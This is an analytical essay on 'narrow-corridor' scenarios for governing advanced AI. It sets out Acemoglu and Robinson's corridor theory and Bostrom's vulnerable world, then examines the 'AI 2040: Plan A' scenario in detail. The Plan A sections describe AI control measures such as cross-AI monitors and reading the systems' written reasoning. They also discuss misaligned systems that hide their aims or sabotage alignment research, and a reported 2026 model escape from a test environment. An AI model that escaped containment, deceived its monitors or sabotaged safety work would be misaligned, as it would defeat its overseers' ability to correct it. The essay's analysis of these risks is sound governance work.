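# Narrow-Corridor Scenarios for Governing the Transition to Advanced AI

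## What is a narrow-corridor scenario?

A narrow-corridor scenario describes how the world could reach very capable artificial intelligence (AI) without disaster, but only if several conditions hold together. The two most important are that someone can monitor AI development well enough to know who is building what, and that rival states cooperate on limits. The corridor runs between uncontrolled races and AI systems that escape human control on one side, and despotic power held by whoever controls the technology on the other.

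These scenarios concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers on the subject often distinguish two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at it. The time between the two could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research. Industrial societies had generations to adapt their laws to the steam engine, but there might be very little time to adapt after an intelligence explosion. This is one reason people who write such scenarios want the institutions in place beforehand.

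### Two failures and the pull between them

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. It becomes more likely when developers hurry, because alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend) takes time and testing that a race may not allow. Power concentration means that a few people or one state use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. This can happen without any technical failure, because a perfectly obedient system would be as useful to someone who seizes power illegitimately as to an elected government.

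The corridor is narrow because measures against one danger make another worse. If the dangers were unrelated, governments could add precautions against each until the money ran out. But stopping an AI race takes inspectors, some control over the supply of computing power and a way to punish cheats, and a government with those powers is better placed to keep the technology for itself. Spreading AI widely, so that nobody can dominate, puts it within reach of careless and malicious people and makes a later stop much harder to arrange.

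A corridor can also be narrow because many things must go right. Suppose a scenario needs five conditions, each with a four-in-five chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. Real conditions are seldom independent, though. For example, states are more willing to sign an agreement if inspectors can catch cheating. When meeting one condition makes another more likely in this way, the simple multiplication underestimates the chance of success. "Narrow" means that few paths reach the good ending, which doesn't by itself make that ending unlikely, because strong incentives could still keep the main actors on one of those paths.

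Most of the conditions concern an agreement, which may be a halt or a managed slowdown. A halt stops the development of more capable general AI. A managed slowdown lets capabilities rise in steps, each allowed only after the parties have met safety conditions. Either kind needs a rule about when it applies. One candidate is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and researchers count training totals in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The parties also need verification, which means ways to check that the others comply. Without it, each has to worry about a covert project, which is AI development hidden from the parties to the agreement.

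### Forecasts, explorations and prescriptions

Some stories that give dates for AI developments are predictions, but others are not. A forecast scenario describes what its authors expect to happen. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is one, and events can prove it wrong. An exploratory scenario is one of several contrasting stories that planners use to test their plans, without claiming that it is the most likely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a clear example of a scenario that does not need to be true. He imagines a past in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, and then works through which policies might have saved civilisation.

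A prescriptive scenario, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a course of action and forecasts its consequences. Narrow-corridor scenarios tend to be prescriptive, and critics can make two different objections to them: that governments will never follow the recommendations, and that the results would be worse than forecast if they did. Neither a policy's political prospects nor its appeal to readers shows whether it would work.

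### Where the phrase comes from

The "narrow corridor" was originally an idea about states. In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) try to explain why some societies have liberty and most, through most of history, have not. Following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, they define liberty as the absence of dominance. A person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they leave her alone. By this definition, a ruler with overwhelmingly capable AI would dominate everyone else even if the ruler treated them kindly.

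Their foil is Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people without a common power over them live in a war of all against all, and that any state strong enough to end the war is worth having. Hobbes named this state the Leviathan, after the biblical sea monster. Acemoglu and Robinson agree with him that liberty needs a strong state and disagree that any strong state will do. They distinguish three conditions:

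- **The absent Leviathan.** No effective central authority exists. People live with violence, or under a "cage of norms", customs that keep the peace at the price of servitude. The book's main example is the Tiv of Nigeria, but a modern state can qualify. Lebanon has held no census since 1932, because its religious communities fear what a well-informed state might do, and its parliament met only twenty-one times between the 2009 election and 2014.
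- **The despotic Leviathan.** The state can enforce its will, and society has no say in how it does so. Nazi Germany and Mao's China are the main cases; in China the famine of the late 1950s killed possibly 45 million people. What makes a state despotic, on this account, is its lack of accountability, and the camps follow from that.
- **The shackled Leviathan.** The state has the same kind of strength, but an organised public can vote its leaders out, protest and, at the limit, rebel. The United States and Britain are the book's examples.

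A diagram in the book plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical. If either starts out much stronger, it weakens the other further. Only in a strip between these two regions does each have to keep growing to match the other. The book calls this contest the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that state and society must grow stronger together. A modern society keeps asking more of its state, including regulation, public services and protection from new threats. Citizens will grant the extra powers only if they trust that they can rein them in, so their own organisations must become stronger too. A state that citizens trust also gets things it cannot easily get by force, such as truthful reports about corruption or business activity. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude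 that shackled states end up with more capacity than despotic ones. Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. They cite bribes for places in Chinese schools, official growth figures that even a future premier distrusted, and a sample of fifty corruption cases in which the guilty officials had sold an average of 41 posts each. These are real weaknesses, but any large state has failures, and ranking states by capacity would require a systematic comparison.

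In the theory, there is no corridor where state and society are both weak. The Tiv could stop a man who was becoming too powerful by accusing him of witchcraft, but they could not control an established ruler, so they were prudent to refuse rulers altogether. A world that could forbid advanced AI but not supervise it would be in a similar position, which is a reasonable argument for a halt rather than a managed slowdown.

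The other part of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, that nobody can engineer liberty from above, is awkward for anyone who designs AI treaties. They illustrate it with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which the gods try to restrain a tyrannical king by creating Enkidu, a double who matches his strength. The two fight, then become friends and make trouble together. On this view, checks and balances are worth little without a mobilised public behind them. A treaty organisation with inspectors and licences, drawn up by experts and signed by heads of state, is a check imposed from above, as Enkidu was.

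### Liberty or survival

AI appears in the book's opening only as a threat, in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast of "digital dictatorships". Later writers have applied the image of a narrow corridor to AI in general, though not always with the same meaning. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) keeps the original sense, in which liberty is at stake. Others use "narrow corridor" and "narrow path" loosely, and many of them are referring to the survival of humanity.

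A society can achieve survival or liberty without the other. A world dictatorship that prevented every AI disaster would secure survival but destroy liberty, while a free society could still die from an engineered plague. A narrow-corridor scenario in the full sense must include both, which is harder to achieve than either one alone.

The theory also fits AI imperfectly in two ways. First, Acemoglu and Robinson describe a state and its own society, whereas most AI plans depend on rival states, and there is no world public with votes and trade unions to shackle a world inspectorate. Second, countries can re-enter their corridor, and European societies left it several times and came back. Humanity could not come back from extinction, and it might not be able to come back from rule by a despot with obedient AI soldiers and police, since he would no longer depend on people who could refuse his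 orders.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper is the best-known statement of the fear that survival may require extraordinary powers of government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people can draw balls but cannot put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have not drawn one yet because of luck, not good policy.

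The imagined nuclear history makes the picture somewhat more convincing. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so only a few states have nuclear weapons. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough to build one, secrecy would have failed eventually, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. A ban on the materials would have been close to hopeless, and no other policy available at the time looks adequate.

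From here the argument proceeds by premises, which deserve separate inspection.

1. *The hypothesis.* If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
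2. *The present condition.* The world today is semi-anarchic in three respects. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what the law forbids. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states where vital security interests are involved. And human motives vary widely: many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
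3. *The alternatives fall short.* Besides better policing and better global governance, one could restrict technology or change people's motives. Neither gives general protection.
4. *The conclusion.* A general ability to survive black balls requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does argue at length for the third premise. Stopping all technology would mean ending invention everywhere, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones is sensible and buys time, but it does not help if the danger lasts and no defence ever arrives. As for motives, he suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per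 cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive the new technology will be, and half as many would-be destroyers is still too many if a single success is enough to ruin civilisation.

How the danger arises determines which of the two remaining remedies is needed. If a technology lets individuals kill millions (his Type-1 vulnerability), states must be able to stop them before they act. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Such policing would not stop states that have their own reasons to do something catastrophic (Type-2a), such as striking first when the side that strikes first survives. Stopping them requires an authority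 that can enforce agreements between states. Some cases need both remedies, because if one state declines to monitor its citizens, one of them could release a plague that reaches every other state.

Bostrom has two further categories. In Type-2b, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden flaw, and well-coordinated, well-meaning people accidentally cause a disaster. A race to superintelligence falls under Type-2a. Bostrom notes that a leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

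Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view, because institutions respond too slowly to some dangers. Decades of known nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament, while a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within hours or days. The machinery for surveillance and global governance would therefore have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, that a world government would be a single point of failure if captured, and that a standby system is "turnkey totalitarianism" for whoever later activates it. He mentions technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs, but doesn't claim that they would hold. He concludes only that the possibility of black balls counts in favour of these powers, and that how much it counts depends on how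 probable the hypothesis is. He adds that one dominant superpower imposing order on the rest would in theory be enough to prevent devastation. This takes his argument to the despotic edge of Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor, where the state becomes too powerful for society to control.

Bostrom's argument is weakest, when applied to AI, in its claim that protection must be general. He shows, fairly convincingly, that partial measures cannot cover every conceivable black ball, but governments facing AI have to cope with only one technology. He calls restricting access to materials and equipment a great way to mitigate some kinds of threat. If dangerous AI can come only from large stocks of specialised chips, inspectors need to watch some buildings and factories, not private homes. If it comes to run on ordinary computers, the case for something like the tags grows stronger. Intrusive policing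 may also embitter people and so enlarge the group it is meant to stop.

### Imposition and erosion

The failures also differ in how humanity loses its shared ability to steer. In unilateral imposition, one actor, which might be a government, a company or a misaligned AI system, gets so far ahead that it can force its will on the rest. In competitive erosion, no actor wins control. Firms and states under pressure hand one decision after another to AI because each step makes sense locally, and whatever brings no competitive advantage gradually disappears, including things that people care about a good deal.

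This pairing puts an AI takeover and a human coup in the same category, although an AI takeover would probably begin in a race and a coup need not. It also identifies a danger that monitoring plans tend to miss, the gradual handover of hiring, lending or targeting to machines through thousands of individually sensible decisions. Such decisions are much harder for a treaty to forbid than a training run above some threshold, and an inspector would find no violation.

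### One system, three policies

To see how the remedies conflict, suppose a developer has trained a system that can do most of an AI researcher's work and can also guide an amateur in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer's government considers three options. Under open release, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Under a single national project, the state merges its leading laboratories, keeps the weights secret and tries to stay ahead of its rivals. Under a jointly monitored programme, rival states agree on limits, inspect one another's data centres and raise capabilities in steps.

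| | Loss of control | Power concentration | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open release** | High: nobody can recall the copies or insist on tests | Low at first, though owners of the most compute gain most | Uncertain: no secret lead to attack, but no means of stopping a race | Highest |
| **Single national project** | Depends on the lead: a long one buys time for safety work, a short one does not | Highest | High: rivals may act before the project succeeds | Low among outsiders until a theft; the state itself is unchecked |
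| **Jointly monitored programme** | Lowest if verification works | Moderate: a few governments hold the keys | Low while the parties trust the inspections | Low if access stays restricted |

These entries are based on reasoning about who holds the system and who can stop it, not on experiments, and some would change if the facts did. For example, open release would look far better if defences against pathogens improved quickly, or if the system's biological advice turned out to add little to what textbooks already say. It would still be irreversible, which is a reason to settle those questions before release.

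A government that starts from open release and worries about misuse can stop releasing future models to the public. This addresses misuse but leaves a small group in control of the strongest systems. If the government worries instead about companies racing each other, it can merge them into a national project. This ends the domestic race but worsens the international one, and a rival that expects to be under the project's power in two years has a reason to sabotage the project now. A large enough lead would ease the pressure to cut corners, so an advocate of the project can fairly claim that it reduces the risk of losing control of AI. But the same lead would frighten the rival and tempt the people in charge at home to abuse their power.

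The jointly monitored programme has the best row in the table and the most demanding assumptions. Its first entry depends on finding covert projects. If inspectors miss one, the honest parties will have slowed down while the cheat has not, which may be worse than an open race in which everyone knows their relative position. False alarms are also dangerous, since a government that wrongly believes its rival is cheating may abandon the agreement or attack. The entry on power concentration depends on the monitoring governments staying suspicious enough of one another to protect everyone else. They might, but they might also find that they have more to gain by working together.

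## What happens in "AI 2040: Plan A"?

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is one of the most detailed narrow-corridor scenarios. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

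*AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that the American government makes good choices. Nearly everything that follows from those choices is a prediction, including how China reacts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries behave naturally in the story and try to thwart America when they have a reason to.

### The race and the election

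"AI 2040: Plan A" starts with AI companies racing to build systems smarter than people. It says they will probably succeed within one to ten years, and it expects the winner to have only a short lead and not to give it up for safety. If the winner aligned its AI, a tiny group, or perhaps one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those systems proposed would amount to taking over the world. The race therefore leaves the corridor whether or not anyone solves alignment.

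AI is a leading issue in the presidential campaign. Both candidates face constant questions about it and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". A series of alarming advances convinces the government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

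Outside readers tend to doubt this step. The columnist in Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The comparison is fair, but "AI 2040: Plan A" takes as a premise that the United States acts wisely. The criticism therefore concerns how likely the scenario is and leaves open whether the plan would work.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to bargain with China over it would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands. It has the legal means to take control, in the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations, and a candidate who promised to take over the unpopular AI companies would have a political advantage over one who promised a treaty. If this is right, a United States that foresaw and feared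 the danger might end up with a single national project, the arrangement most likely to concentrate power. Two national projects could still sign a treaty with each other, but the many independent companies that Plan A needs would no longer exist.

### The agreement of 2029

In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race. "AI 2040: Plan A" gives two reasons why China would accept. First, its leaders share some of the American worries, since AI is disrupting their society too and they cannot rule out a catastrophe. Second, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The second reason holds only if China is still behind in 2029 and doubts that it can catch up.

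The same reasoning makes it harder to win support for the deal in Washington, because the leader gives up its lead. Kokotajlo answers, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, that AI threatens its owner in ways that nuclear weapons do not. A country's warheads are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president cannot easily use them to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence could turn on its owner, and it would be very useful to a president who wanted to become a dictator. This is a good argument for American voters but a weaker one for a president, who might expect to be the person in charge.

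Under the agreement, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the paperwork to the American rules for addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator. Other countries join later with little real say, but in return for following the rules they get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

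Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than diplomats who sign a treaty and go home. American and Soviet staff worked this way during the Second World War, when the two governments planned a common war while the Soviets spied on the American bomb project. Their alliance shows that rivals can work closely without trusting each other. But they were already fighting a visible enemy, and their partnership ended soon after its defeat. In Plan A, many officials on both sides would still consider the danger speculative.

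Without the deal in the scenario, AI systems would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed that year. The agreement therefore comes about a year before it would have been too late. *AI 2040: Plan A* says that a concrete story needed concrete dates and that the time remaining is uncertain. In July 2026, Kokotajlo gave his own median estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*: full automation by the end of 2028. If he is right, an agreement in 2029 would come after the event it is supposed to prevent.

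### A rising ceiling in the early 2030s

Under Plan A, existing companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in America and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, continue to train and sell stronger AI systems after 2029. They work in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Customers everywhere can use the systems.

Kokotajlo describes the policy as four principles. The first is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions, so that progress continues at roughly its ordinary pace. The second is to publish AI research, including how companies train their models and which values they train into them, while keeping conversations with customers private. The third, spreading AI widely, largely follows from the first two, because other companies and countries will catch up if nobody can speed ahead and everybody can read the leader's methods.

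"AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that requiring companies to publish their algorithms will weaken the race. A leading company stays ahead today mainly because its algorithms are better, so it has a strong reason to find further improvements first. Once it has to publish them, a discovery helps its rivals almost as much as itself, and rushing to make one is no longer worthwhile. Researchers outside the company can also see unsafe practices and test the safety methods. The years gained this way go into alignment.

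The argument is plausible for algorithms, but companies could still compete over chips, data and customers. A government might also want a lead for military reasons, even when no company can profit from one. The firms with the best algorithms would lose market share and presumably lobby against the rule. The American government would also give up some of its ability to dominate the world, and it may value that ability more than it admits.

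Open publication also risks spreading dangerous methods. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware that no data-centre inspector could monitor. He wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Defenders of the plan replied that it includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims. They were open to stricter rules if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm. The disagreement is partly about how much computing power the next breakthroughs will need, which nobody knows yet.

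Because the plan holds algorithms back, most of the progress in the 2030s comes from additional chips. If the deal collapsed after several years, the countries would resume the race with ten or perhaps a hundred times as much compute as they had in 2029, and the intelligence explosion would be correspondingly faster. The fourth principle is therefore that progress should be reversible. Each side should be able to destroy the chips that the other has added since the deal, an arrangement that "AI 2040: Plan A" calls mutually assured compute destruction.

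A later, faster race might not be more dangerous than an earlier one. The racers would know more about alignment than they did in 2029, and they would not have to go as fast as possible. The answer would depend on how much the research done in between had achieved, which would be hard to judge at the time.

A Lightcone staff member who helped produce the scenario prefers a reversed version of the policy, which he calls Plan A*. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and put less effort into holding back algorithms. He thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Far fewer chips would be available if the race resumed, but the plan would give up much of the growth that makes Plan A attractive to voters.

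### The pause and the work on alignment

In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. By then AI matches the best human experts in almost every field, and is faster and cheaper. "AI 2040: Plan A" sets the limit there on the view that people could still contain such systems, but not a superintelligence.

The plan does not assume that these expert systems are aligned. Present methods, which work imperfectly on present systems, might work about as well on them. If they don't, the developers fall back on control, which means arranging matters so that an AI system cannot do serious damage even if it wants to. *Introducing Plan A* describes the precautions:

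- The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and guards search people at the doors for storage devices.
- AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors.
- People and deliberately misaligned AI systems keep attacking the defences to find weak points.
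- Monitors read the systems' written reasoning. Developers have less reason to make it unreadable for the sake of speed, because they are no longer racing.

Researchers also create misaligned systems under strict conditions to learn how they behave. If a system nevertheless makes progress towards escaping, the humans prepare to bargain with it.

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that these arrangements would hold. In July an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and attack another company, Hugging Face. The model was well below the capability level at which Plan A pauses, but it was also contained much less securely than models in the scenario's data centres, and its developer was racing competitors. The incident shows that controlling AI is already difficult at present standards, but it gives little indication of what a decade of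 effort could achieve.

Bargaining looks like the least dependable precaution. It is unclear why an AI system of 2035 would keep its word, or whether a system that its developers retrain and copy has enough continuity for its promises to mean much. Developers in the scenario come under pressure to train truth-seeking AI in 2033, but lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037. Until then, humans would be making deals without a good way to test whether the AI was sincere. Even a perfect lie detector would pass a system that wrongly believed itself to be aligned.

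The roadmap for alignment starts with these contained systems. Researchers first get useful work out of AI that may not be trustworthy and use it to build better AI. They study the systems' internal workings and redesign the data and training until they have expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative in practice, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. They then set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. In the best case, this leads to a new kind of AI built on mathematics that lets people prove, for example, that it will accept correction.

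Each stage requires slightly more trust than the last, and the first stage is the hardest to justify. An AI system trying to sabotage alignment research might produce work that looks excellent. The authors hope that systems at this level will not be thoroughly hostile and that monitoring will catch any that are. By 2038 in the scenario, alignment is a science with standard procedures, and developers can write a system's goals directly into its weights.

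Alexander expects the project to need tens of billions of researcher-years in total. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people, who would do a hundred billion researcher-years of work each calendar year and could therefore finish the project in months. If the pause still lasts for years, something other than the supply of researchers must be limiting progress, such as the time it takes to run experiments or to convince people that the results are sound. Kokotajlo thinks that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but that trustworthy AI researchers could plausibly finish in a few years.

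The dates are also less firm than they look. *Introducing Plan A* describes spending about ten years with the expert-level systems, while the story allows roughly five, from the mid-2030s to 2040. The plan permits the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but a delay would prolong the period in which everything depends on the agreement. The authors warn that if the world goes too slowly, the deal might collapse, hidden chips might eventually be enough for a secret project, and better hardware might put dangerous AI within reach of an ordinary university. Alexander adds that the risk from other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates while the world waits for help from AI.

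### An economy that almost doubles every year

Even with this slowdown, "AI 2040: Plan A" forecasts that economic growth will reach about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. An economy growing at 2.5 per cent a year, a respectable rate for a rich country, takes about twenty-five years to expand that much. American growth then stays above 80 per cent until the end of the decade. According to a footnote, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 per cent a year.

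The forecasts assume that AI can replace nearly all human labour, and that firms can multiply it in a way they never could with workers. The number of expert-level AI systems doubles once or twice a year, and robots build the factories that build more robots. The forecasts also assume that governments limit growth, rather than a lack of materials or customers. In the scenario, the countries agree to cap their total production of robots and compute at four times the previous year's, and growth stays below one doubling a year. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where all parties can watch for weapons and dangerous biology.

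The cap exists partly because unequal growth would start another arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, about one for every two people in today's workforce, plus the equivalent of five billion H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. Companies want more than that, and a permit for one robot costs about 200,000 dollars, which still looks low if the robot can work around the clock for years.

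Negotiating this cap on robots could be harder than negotiating the ceiling on capabilities. A quota based on population would give China about four times the American allowance. One based on the number of robots each country already has would also favour China, whose factories have far more of them. Negotiators would have to define a robot, and neither side has an obvious compromise to offer. If machines begin to displace large numbers of workers before 2032, American voters will demand limits while the Chinese government feels less pressure to accept them. It would be sensible to leave robots out of the first agreement so that a dispute over them does not delay the rules on AI.

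By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, compared with roughly 60 per cent of adults today. A citizen's dividend replaces wages. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, because the government ties it to the amount of compute and adjusts it for very rapidly falling prices. A figure of $45,000 for 2032 also circulates, so the early amounts are uncertain.

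The later amount needs even more caution. Payments rise 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 to $1.6 million, while an economy that at most doubles each year can grow no more than fourfold. The government could pay out a larger share of output, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Much of it probably comes from how "AI 2040: Plan A" converts collapsing prices into dollars. Such conversions become unreliable when some goods are nearly free and others, such as a house on a particular street, are as scarce as ever. The forecast that people will be much richer is more believable than any particular sum.

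Money would not replace everything people lose with their jobs. Kokotajlo worries that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Workers can strike and taxpayers can make demands, but people who live on a dividend have only their votes and whatever organisations they manage to keep. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict trouble, since the state gains power while society loses one of its main sources of strength. "AI 2040: Plan A" answers that competing companies in several countries supply similar AI, with values that anyone can inspect, so no single firm can quietly manipulate an election. This gives the public less protection from the government that pays the dividend than from the companies.

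Kokotajlo is much less confident about social life than about output. He expects the political factions of 2037 to argue over questions that hardly exist today, and he expects some ideologies to disappear. But people will still think at human speed, even with AI assistants that think a hundred times faster, and he expects this to slow social change. It may also slow economic growth where growth depends on decisions by courts, voters and local authorities.

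"AI 2040: Plan A" also relies on AI to improve those decisions. Forecasting systems advise voters, journalists and politicians, and build a good enough track record that people trust their predictions about which policies will work. This trust lets a gridlocked political system pass the dividend and the other reforms. This is the most convenient part of the story, because people often reject good advice when they dislike its consequences for themselves, and a more accurate forecast would not change those consequences.

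### Handing over in 2040

In 2040, once people are very confident that the expert-level systems are aligned, they give AI what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Humans keep the policy layer, so a president or a Chinese leader still makes the day-to-day decisions. An aligned AI system controls the nuclear missiles and the other means of seizing power, and it refuses to assist a coup or launch missiles for no reason.

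The AI systems would have the final say over the means people use to break agreements, run secret projects and wage war. This is meant to remove the dangers that made waiting risky. The systems need not share one set of values. Each country, or each company or person within it, might choose its own, and the systems would then bargain to settle conflicts. This assumes that many systems of similar strength exist in 2040. The plan's transparency rules make that more likely but can't ensure it.

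Superintelligence follows in the same year, when the AI systems start an intelligence explosion of their own. The speed of this last step, and therefore the date in the title, is a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that if the systems asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them, because the handover has already removed most of the harm that delay would cause. The superintelligent systems then help human governments resolve what they can of the remaining philosophical questions and plan the settlement of space.

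The handover fits badly with the idea of liberty behind the narrow corridor, because an AI system with the final say over every weapon would have the power to dominate people even if it never used it. One possible reply is that an aligned system's interference would not be arbitrary, because it would follow values that people had chosen and inspected, but this holds only if the alignment work of the 2030s succeeds. The plan is designed to keep progress reversible until 2040, yet humans could not reverse the handover unless the AI systems agreed.

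People who dislike this ending can still accept the earlier part of the plan. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of the debate over giving control to AI, the computer scientist Boaz Barak defends keeping humans in charge. He would use aligned AI to monitor other AI systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would work only if AI improved slowly enough for the monitors to keep up, and Barak has no good method of ensuring that. Plan A is largely a proposal for how to do it. One could adopt its ceiling and its pause while leaving humans in control of the missiles for as long as the agreement lasted.

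Mowshowitz doubts that a position of this kind is stable. As far as he can tell, the alternatives to a handover are either worse or would not last, except for never building superintelligence. If he is right, Plan A's ending is an unavoidable drawback of its starting point, and the choice is between a careful handover and a permanent halt.

### Why the authors prefer Plan A

"AI 2040: Plan A" presents Plan A alongside four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which represent the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence or fail to respond. Plan S is a nearly complete halt of unspecified length. The alternatives get much less space. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said he wrote short stories for plans such as B and S, with less detail and ambiguous endings.

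Their case against any course that leaves the race running depends mostly on how long alignment takes. A leader that is a few months ahead could in principle spend those months on safety and still finish first. If a few months were enough, a responsible company or government could manage without a treaty. Kokotajlo thinks they are nowhere near enough. 80,000 Hours reports several of his reasons:

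- Some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A clever misaligned system might conceal its aims while it was weak, so developers could not rely on testing, noticing the fault and fixing it.
- Between present systems and superintelligence there may be several changes in the basic design of AI, each with many training runs. If developers have to stop and start again a few times, the delays add up.
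- Safety may have a price that developers must pay in time, as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more to build than one without.

The first reason is the best, because it also explains why experience with today's systems offers only limited reassurance. The reasons show that a plan with only months to spare is fragile, but they don't show how much time would be enough, and Kokotajlo says he is not sure even a decade would be. Readers who think alignment is fairly easy will see less need for the treaty, and those who think it is very hard will prefer a longer halt.

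A lead also does nothing to prevent the concentration of power. If the leader succeeds, it controls the only superintelligences, and everyone else is protected mainly by the good intentions it started with. "AI 2040: Plan A" suggests that the heads of the leading AI companies understand the danger and continue because each thinks he is a lesser evil than his rivals. It accepts that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but refuses to recommend a course so likely to end in extinction or a global dictatorship.

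Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events in the plan. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, he argues, so slowing America slows China too. In the story, the American government holds back before 2029 because of warnings that China would carry on alone and gain an advantage. If Kokotajlo is right, that risk is smaller than the analysts believe, and the president could begin without waiting for Chinese agreement. It is unclear how long a one-sided slowdown could last, because China could learn to make progress without following the United States.

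The comparison between the plans is still uneven. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) notes that nobody has published a scenario for any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing ones. A detailed plan exposes more of its difficulties, so Plan A may look worse than it should beside vaguer proposals. But its authors have also spent much longer looking for answers to those difficulties than anyone has spent on the alternatives. They are least confident in preferring it to Plan S, which one of them called a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

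## How do proposals for a long halt differ?

Plan S, the near-total halt that AI 2040 hesitates to reject, resembles proposals that others have worked out in more detail. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), argues for building AI as a tool and refusing to build AGI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about losing control of AI, drafted a text that states could sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

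All three proposals would let people keep using much of today's AI. They differ most in where they set the limit and in what would have to happen before anyone could exceed it.

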